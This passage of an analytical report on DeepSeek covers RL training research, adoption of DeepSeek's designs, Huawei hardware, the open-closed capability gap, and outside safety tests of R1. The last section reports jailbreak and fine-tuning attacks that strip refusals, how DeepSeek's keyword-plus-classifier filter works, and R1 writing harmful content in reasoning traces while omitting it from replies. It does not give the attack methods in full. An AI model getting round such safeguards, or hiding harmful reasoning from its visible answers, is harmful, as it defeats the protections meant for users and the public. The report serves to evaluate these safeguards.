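*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but GRPO's clipping makes them strengthen what the model already tends to do. Once a token's probability falls below the lower limit, only positive advantages still affect it, so the average push is upwards, while above the upper limit only negative advantages do, so the average push is downwards. A token with a probability of 85% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so only the upward push applies to it. Qwen tended to reason by writing computer code that it couldn't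 run, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found another reason for the gains. They showed models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen also completed 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or a test published in May 2025, after the model's release. Qwen's pretraining text must have contained many of the older problems.

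The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined it. With correct rewards, Qwen did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before RL, so RL did more than retrieve memorised answers. The reward in this experiment gave partial credit for near misses, which makes learning easier than with R1-Zero's reward, which marked answers only right or wrong.

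These results weaken some of the evidence from replications. The Hong Kong group's first project used the same Qwen model, and random rewards produced nearly as large a rise on MATH-500 as that project had reported. Most other early replications also started from Qwen models.

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, lists clipping, leaked questions and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, but leaves the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, because none of its datasets appear in Alibaba's list of sources. That list may be incomplete, so this is weaker evidence than a test of what the model can recite. Low starting scores may also have inflated some gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several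 RL papers with official results for the same models and found discrepancies, listing *Spurious Rewards* first.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave models random rewards for their answers to meaningless strings of tokens. The final accuracy depended strongly on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The string itself contains no mathematics to learn, so any improvement must have come from what the model already knew, a point on which the rival explanations agree.

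### What happens with hundreds of attempts

A model's score on a single attempt can't distinguish a new ability from an old one that has become more reliable. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

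$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. RL raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero, because the model no longer produces the rare correct answers.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
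| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL more than doubles the score on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes the RL-trained model by the eighth attempt. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 450 steps on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. On those problems, the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems that the model had not trained on, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

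Yue and colleagues also compared a Qwen base model with its RL-trained version on AIME 2024, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL model solved. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, the small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces beat its base model however many attempts both had. They conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning, while current RL makes a model find its existing ones more often.

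That is still a large improvement for most users, because someone who gets 256 answers and can't tell which is right has gained little. The distinction matters most where software can check the answers, as in much of programming, because a team can then get some of the benefit of RL by running a base model many times.

### Objections to the pass@k result

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. RL makes a model's answers less varied, so it makes fewer lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that RL then helps at every number of attempts $k$.

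Yue and colleagues had already checked whether lucky guesses explained the base models' lead. When they removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, the base models still overtook the RL models on the remaining 18. They also read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The base models also overtook the RL models in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the lead, but not all of it.

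The training was also short. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so in 450 steps the model went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. R1-Zero trained for far longer but saw each question only a few times. Repetition on a small set could by itself make a model's answers less varied. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, is the usual counterexample. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites its gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models had done badly.

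The choice of base model matters too. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the RL version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for every $k$ up to 128. The base model rarely checked its work, so it had more to gain from RL than Qwen did.

### A test with known pretraining data

In most of these experiments, only the base model's developer knew what data it had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A generator set the number of arithmetic operations in each problem, from 2 to 10. The team then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

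On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, similar to what Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, RL also raised pass@128, by up to 42 points, when the team trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training directly on problems that were far too hard did not have this effect.

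The experiment offers a good explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. Pretraining had covered school and contest mathematics so thoroughly that Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, which left RL almost nothing to add. RL can help most on problems that a model already solves occasionally, as V3's base model did on AIME 2024.

The team also tested whether RL could transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. RL failed when examples from the new setting made up none of the pretraining text, or only 0.1%. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

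Another comparison split a fixed amount of computation between RL and mid-training, an intermediate stage in which developers train the model on text closer to the intended tasks. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mid-training may partly explain why Qwen responds to RL so much better than Llama.

These models had fewer than 1/6,000 as many parameters as V3 and did only one kind of arithmetic, so the thresholds may not apply to larger models. The general pattern is more likely to hold, because GRPO needs at least some correct answers to learn from.

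### Experiments from 2026

More recent work has looked for changes inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly present by the end. Other features already existed in the base model and only grew stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the model's processing, and the 13 features may have been present early in RL but too weak to detect.

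*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through pretraining, mid-training and RL, and concludes that reasoning models inherit it from earlier training. It also cites a report that checking emerged during RL in a model with about a trillion parameters, but notes that nobody had measured how often the base model already used words like "wait".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the best case that RL creates new abilities, arguing that it improves simple steps the model can already do, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it in 35% of attempts, which is a new ability for anyone using the model, even though each step has only become more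 reliable.

A developer can extend this process by choosing problems in order of difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL gets stuck because the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward, and that a well-ordered curriculum can overcome this.

Together, the experiments suggest that RL makes existing skills reliable and can combine them into solutions the base model would almost never find, but can't supply skills that pretraining left out. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of R1-Zero, which was trained for much longer and started from a much stronger base model.

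### Who gains most from the recipe

If a strong base model is a precondition, the published method most helps laboratories that already have one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gives a rough idea of how much the base model matters. The same algorithm and a similar number of problems left Llama 3.1 8B at 0.2% on AIME 2024 but raised Qwen2.5 32B from 4.5% to 27.2%. A laboratory with only a weak base model would have gained little from DeepSeek's report.

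Few organisations can pretrain a model like V3, so the recipe alone would have spread reasoning ability mainly among large companies and well-funded states. But anyone can download open base models such as V3 and Alibaba's Qwen for free, and these already have the mathematics, coding and self-checking abilities that RL needs. Releasing such models therefore probably helped smaller developers more than the R1 report did.

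Free models have also improved, so the RL stage has become easier. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) rejected Llama 3.1 8B as too weak to train on a puzzle about reversing mathematical functions, and the newer Qwen3 4B as too strong. The Qwen model, half the size of the Llama, reached 97.8% after only 20 steps of RL.

The need for a good base model could still slow some uses. The experiment with 100-million-parameter models suggests that if developers leave a dangerous subject out of pretraining, RL alone may not teach it to the model. But anyone who has the weights and suitable text can continue the pretraining, and a small amount of text was enough to change how Llama responded to RL. Leaving a subject out would therefore be a stronger barrier when good text on it is hard to find.

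## Which developers and states took up DeepSeek's methods

The clearest evidence that other companies copied V3's design is in the configuration files they publish with their models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral, and GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai all combine latent attention with many small experts and one shared expert.

| Model | Released | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Experts used per token | Attention | Parameters, total and active |
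|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 61 | 256 | 8 + 1 shared | Latent | 671 billion, 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 61 | 384 | 8 + 1 shared | Latent | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 61 | 128 | 4 + 1 shared | Latent | 675 billion, 41 billion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 78 | 256 | 8 + 1 shared | Latent, with DeepSeek's sparse attention | 744 billion, 40 billion |

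Like V3, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 have 61 layers and represent each token with 7,168 numbers. Two teams are unlikely to have chosen both figures by chance, and Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2, acknowledges in its technical report that the design is similar to V3's. Moonshot used more experts than V3 and half as many attention heads, 64 instead of 128. In its tests, using 128 heads lowered the loss by only about 1% but increased the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

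Mistral used half as many experts as DeepSeek and made each one twice as large. Z.ai added sparse attention to GLM-5, so the model processes each new token using only a selection of the earlier ones. DeepSeek had published that technique less than five months before GLM-5 came out.

These companies also drew on their own work. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with its own optimiser, and Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model a year before V3. They probably adopted V3's structure partly for convenience, because software that already runs V3 needs few changes to run a model with the same structure.

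Alibaba adopted fewer of DeepSeek's methods. Its Qwen3-235B uses many small experts, an idea Alibaba credits to DeepSeek's January 2024 paper, but it has no shared expert and uses the older grouped-query attention instead of latent attention. A July 2025 version of the model scores 145.8 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which has latent attention, scores 145.6. So a developer could reach that level without latent attention. The index doesn't measure the cost of serving long conversations, where latent attention helps most.

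### GRPO in other developers' training reports

Developers usually name their RL algorithm when they publish a technical report, which makes GRPO easy to trace.

| Model | Developer | Algorithm | Reasoning traces used before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (April 2025) | Microsoft | GRPO | From OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (spring 2025) | Nvidia | GRPO | From R1 and other models |
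| Qwen3-235B (May 2025) | Alibaba | GRPO, later GSPO | From Alibaba's own QwQ-32B |
| Magistral Medium (June 2025) | Mistral | GRPO with changes | None |
| Olmo 3 Think (November 2025) | Ai2 | GRPO with changes | From R1 and QwQ-32B |

Magistral Medium is the closest commercial parallel to R1-Zero. Mistral started from its own instruction-tuned model, used no reasoning traces from other models, and raised the AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6% with RL alone. Most of its changes to GRPO had appeared three months earlier in ByteDance's DAPO. Mistral also rewarded answers for staying in the user's language, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

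Alibaba trained Qwen3 in four stages much like R1's. The first reinforcement learning stage used only 3,995 questions and 170 steps, and raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Alibaba trained most of the smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the larger ones, which it found took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage training.

Nvidia used both DeepSeek's model and its method. It fine-tuned a shortened version of Llama 3.1 405B partly on R1's traces, then ran GRPO for about 140,000 GPU hours so that it would outperform R1. DeepSeek spent a similar 147,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and R1, though Nvidia used faster chips. For its smaller models, Nvidia found that distillation worked better than RL on reasoning problems.

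The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, published the training data and code for Olmo 3, while DeepSeek has released neither for R1. A developer who wants a complete working example can now use Ai2's instead of piecing one together from DeepSeek's papers. GRPO is a standard option in TRL, veRL, OpenRLHF and Nvidia's NeMo RL, so some teams may have chosen it because the software offered it first.

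The many developers who adopted DeepSeek's methods evidently found them useful, but some had alternatives and might have succeeded without them. Ai2 had trained its Tülu 3 models with PPO and verifiable rewards in November 2024, two months before R1, and named the approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the term researchers still use. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with its own algorithm, which, like DeepSeek's, compared answers to the same question. Both groups would probably have continued on much the same path without the R1 report. This is less clear for Mistral, which had not released a reasoning model before Magistral.

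Published reports are also a biased sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their training, so outsiders cannot tell whether they borrowed anything from DeepSeek. A state laboratory or careless company that used the methods in secret would not appear in these reports either, and those cases matter most for proliferation.

### From training code to Huawei's chips

In February 2025, DeepSeek released code including FlashMLA, which computes latent attention; DeepEP, which carries tokens between experts on different chips; and DeepGEMM, which multiplies 8-bit matrices. vLLM and SGLang, free programs that many companies use to serve models, soon added support for them. Other companies then had a ready-made way to run large mixture-of-experts models efficiently, which a written description could not have given them.

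DeepSeek at first kept its complete serving engine private. In April 2025 it said that the engine was too closely tied to its internal systems and that a small research team could not maintain a large public project. On 20 October 2026 it released a version called DeepInfer, without the code that manages the key-value cache or spreads the load across machines (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*). In a blog post, DeepSeek described how both missing parts work.

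DeepInfer is of limited use to small groups. At release, it ran only one model, V4.1-Flash, and supported Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950 but not the older Nvidia Hopper chips that DeepSeek used to train V3. The smallest setup DeepSeek considers efficient needs 128 GPUs, half to process prompts and half to generate answers.

The production code for Ascend chips followed on 1 December. In a two-hour sample of DeepSeek's own traffic, the system began answering prompts of about 98,000 tokens after a median of 0.28 seconds and produced roughly 138 tokens per second for each user. TechNode notes that most of the input came from a cache. Another company running the same code without DeepSeek's cache manager may not match those figures.

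When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, the Chinese chipmakers Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon quickly updated their software to run it, according to Tom's Hardware. A year later, DeepSeek added support for Huawei's Ascend chips to FlashMLA, DeepEP, DeepGEMM and other libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade, because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. In line with that forecast, DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

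In June 2026 a group in Shenzhen announced that it had further trained V4 Pro, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, using at least 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Training a model is much harder than running a finished one. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) lists the partners as Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. A project team at one of the institutes appears to have organised the work, so it was not simply a Huawei project.

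The run adjusted all of the model's weights and lasted more than 1,500 steps without interruption, according to *国产算力成功完成万亿级AI大模型全参数后训练*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. The chips did useful work at over 30% of their peak speed, not far below the 35 to 39% that DeepSeek's Nvidia chips reached in training V3. This is fairly good evidence that Ascend chips can handle the communication between experts, which is the hard part of training such a model.

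The team has not said whether it used GRPO or any other RL method. The two accounts give no test scores, so it isn't clear that the training improved V4. The team also didn't have to pretrain a model. The work still matters for export controls because a group without access to Nvidia chips can download a very large model and retrain all of it.

### Governments and armed forces

Most documented government use involves DeepSeek's models, not its training methods. Chinese authorities began using the models soon after R1's release. In February 2025, for example, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI civil servants", software assistants that use DeepSeek's model to help with paperwork and requests from the public.

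Military use is harder to confirm. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and its suppliers. Reuters reported that October that its own review of patents, research papers and tenders had found a dozen tenders that year in which military bodies asked for DeepSeek's models, compared with one for Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Tenders and trade shows are good evidence of interest, but not of what soldiers use or how well it works.

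An army that downloads R1 needs no knowledge of GRPO. It gets a capable model, but it depends on DeepSeek or someone else for the next one. A state that learns the method can make its own, and there are a few public cases:

- **United Arab Emirates.** Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university, MBZUAI, and the technology group G42 released K2 Think in September 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning traces and then trained it with GRPO.
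- **India.** The start-up Sarvam, which received computing power from the government's IndiaAI programme, used latent attention in a 105-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch.
- **France.** The armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. If it uses Mistral Large 3 or a successor with the same structure, DeepSeek's design has reached a NATO military without any DeepSeek model.

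None of these projects fits the picture of a reckless state acquiring a dangerous technology.

### How far behind the leading models

If DeepSeek's openness let others catch up, the gap between open and closed models should be small or shrinking. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about two to eight months.

The largest comes from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. On 1 May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It tested models on nine benchmarks in five domains and combined the results with a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

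$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results and put ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that an earlier American model, GPT-5 from August 2025, had similar ability to V4 Pro.

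The table shows results in percent for six of the nine tests. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language, ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CTF-Archive-Diamond of 285 hacking challenges.

| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
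| PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 is close to the American models on the first three tests and far behind on the last three. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, so those last three tests account for half of the overall score, and the choice of tests largely determines the result. CAISI built PortBench and the hacking test itself, and outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI has not published it. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

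Some of these criticisms have good answers. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. It ran V4 on rented GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely. Tests that developers have never seen are also the fairest way to check whether a model has merely learned to do well on familiar ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 is level with models only two months older.

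V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves fewer than half as many hacking challenges, so a single number for ability is a crude summary. CAISI also gave every model the same token budget, regardless of price. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, and a user might spend the savings on more attempts.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. This is half the lag CAISI found, but Epoch AI compares open with closed models and uses many more benchmarks, while CAISI compares Chinese with American models. Converting points into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI likens 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The error ranges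 are also wide, at about 148 to 159 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

The gap seems to be larger in hacking, which helps explain CAISI's result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in that field. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

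Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simpler measure. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this count, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, the time since o1-preview's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared in November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

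Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives another estimate of the lag, about 4.4 months. It is based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Open with closed models, average since January | 4 months |
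| UK AI Security Institute | August | Open with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | About 3 months |

These figures cover different models, skills and dates, so they conflict less than they seem to. They probably all understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are, because they include only released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

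It is less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI measured a lag of about three months in October 2025, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the later figure as a slight widening. Mozilla found the gap narrowing, with the length of tasks that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in under a year, but few trends in AI hold for that long.

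*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between open models and the leading ones moves in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how it did so and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three catch-up times are weak evidence for a forecast, but the account fits the way R1 followed o1. It also suggests that rivals can often work out an advance for themselves, in which case DeepSeek's reports may have saved them less time than the number of adopters implies.

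None of these measures can isolate what DeepSeek's publications contributed. Open models also improved because their developers bought more chips, collected better data and, according to American companies, copied American models. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much harm the trailing model could do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, half a year behind the leaders in hacking, had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 each.

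## What outside tests found about the safety of DeepSeek's models

How much harm a downloaded model could do depends on its capabilities and on whether it refuses dangerous requests. Since January 2025, security companies, a rival developer, research groups and a US government agency have tested DeepSeek's models for both. They largely agree that the refusals are easy to get around, but they tested different versions under different conditions, and most had a stake in the result.

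### Bare weights and the hosted service

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them also gets the refusals. The developer can also run filters on its own servers, but these service-level safeguards aren't part of the download.

DeepSeek described its filter for R1 in the supplement to the expanded R1 paper. A program checks each user message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, the system sends the message, R1's answer and a set of safety rules to V3, and withdraws the answer if V3 classifies it as breaking a rule. DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter, but the MIT License doesn't require one.

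Tests of the hosted service show what ordinary users of DeepSeek's app will encounter, but tests of the model weights alone are more relevant to proliferation because someone planning harm can run the model without any filter. Even these tests understate what a determined user can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its results a lower bound because CAISI tried to get around the model's refusals using only prompts, while people who run an open model themselves can remove the refusals altogether.

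In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI showed that fine-tuning can do this. It fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and the model then complied with harmful requests. The same approach worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These closed models had the same weakness, but their developers can screen the training data customers send or stop offering fine-tuning. DeepSeek can't do either for a model that people have already downloaded.

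People who download a model can also make it safer. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

### The first tests of R1

Cisco, an American networking and security company, published the best-known early test soon after R1's release. Its researchers worked with the University of Pennsylvania and picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. An automated program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. With R1, it succeeded on all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

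The program succeeded on 26% of the requests with OpenAI's o1 and 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. SecurityWeek reported that the comparison also included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The success rate with the Llama model was 96%, according to Futurism. That is 48 requests out of 50, so the difference from R1 could easily be chance.

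The Llama result also weakens Cisco's explanation that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Meta's model took far more computing time to train than V3, yet it resisted jailbreaks almost as badly as R1. Cisco doesn't say whether it ran R1 itself or used a hosted version, so it isn't clear whether any filter was on. Cisco also sells a product for testing and protecting AI systems, and its post recommends that businesses use third-party guardrails.

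Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, tested R1 in the same month. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) found that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to write insecure code. It compared R1 with GPT-4o on toxic language and with Claude 3 Opus on bias. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because 11 times could mean 1.1% against 0.1% or 55% against 5%.

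Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more serious charge in an interview with Schneider (2025) for *ChinaTalk*, published on 5 February. He said Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than nearly any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" (quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*).

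In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test of R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, in written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Questions for the Record*, Clark 2025). The test used 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two of Anthropic's own Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 and so answered about half. The gap is large but smaller than Amodei's remark suggests. The original R1 may have refused even less often than the update.

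Clark also says the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks. A model that answers every question about weapons adds little danger if its answers are no better than the information people can already find.

*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that weak guardrails and open weights together let malicious users do things that Western models still largely prevent, such as generating complete working malware. Cisco's test supports this for the closed models that resisted best, but not for Llama, a Western model that is also freely downloadable.

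Some Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* quotes a WeChat account that warned against using AI safety as "a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Amodei was a competitor, but DeepSeek's own results later showed that R1's safeguards were indeed weak.

### DeepSeek's own safety report

DeepSeek's report covers the original R1. The company wrote 560 questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, each in Chinese and English, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

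| Model | Direct questions | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, bare | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3, bare | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate without the filter and says the filter makes its service much safer. The moderate rating is fair for direct questions. When DeepSeek translated the questions into 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2% for safety without the filter, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and 85.9% with it, while Claude scored 88.3%. But jailbreaks made R1 without the filter give unsafe answers 86% of the time, more than twice as often as any other model in the table.

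DeepSeek's text also says that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter. The filter reduced unsafe answers in that category from 28.9%, the highest rate of all the models tested, to 6.6%.

The filter achieved its results partly by refusing many questions. With it, R1 refused 27% of direct questions, up from 6% without it, and 87% of those with a jailbreak. DeepSeek paired ready-made jailbreak texts with questions at random, so an attack adapted to this filter might succeed more often.

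R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them is more informative than comparing R1 with o1. Jailbreaks raised V3's share of unsafe answers by 19 percentage points and R1's by 61. R1's later training evidently left it with weaker safeguards than V3's, but the two models differed in both fine-tuning and RL, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

Part of the problem was in the reasoning traces. On HarmBench, bare R1's safety score was 58% when DeepSeek judged only the final reply, but 35% when it included the trace. V3 scored 67%. R1 sometimes wrote harmful material while reasoning and then left it out of its reply, so a user who could read the trace would still see it. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

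DeepSeek also reports that R1 averages 85.9% on six public safety benchmarks without the filter and 95.0% with it. However, it gives a separate score for the unfiltered model only on HarmBench. Both averages use the same scores for the other five benchmarks, so the 85.9% figure probably makes the unfiltered model look safer than it is.

### The US government's tests in 2025

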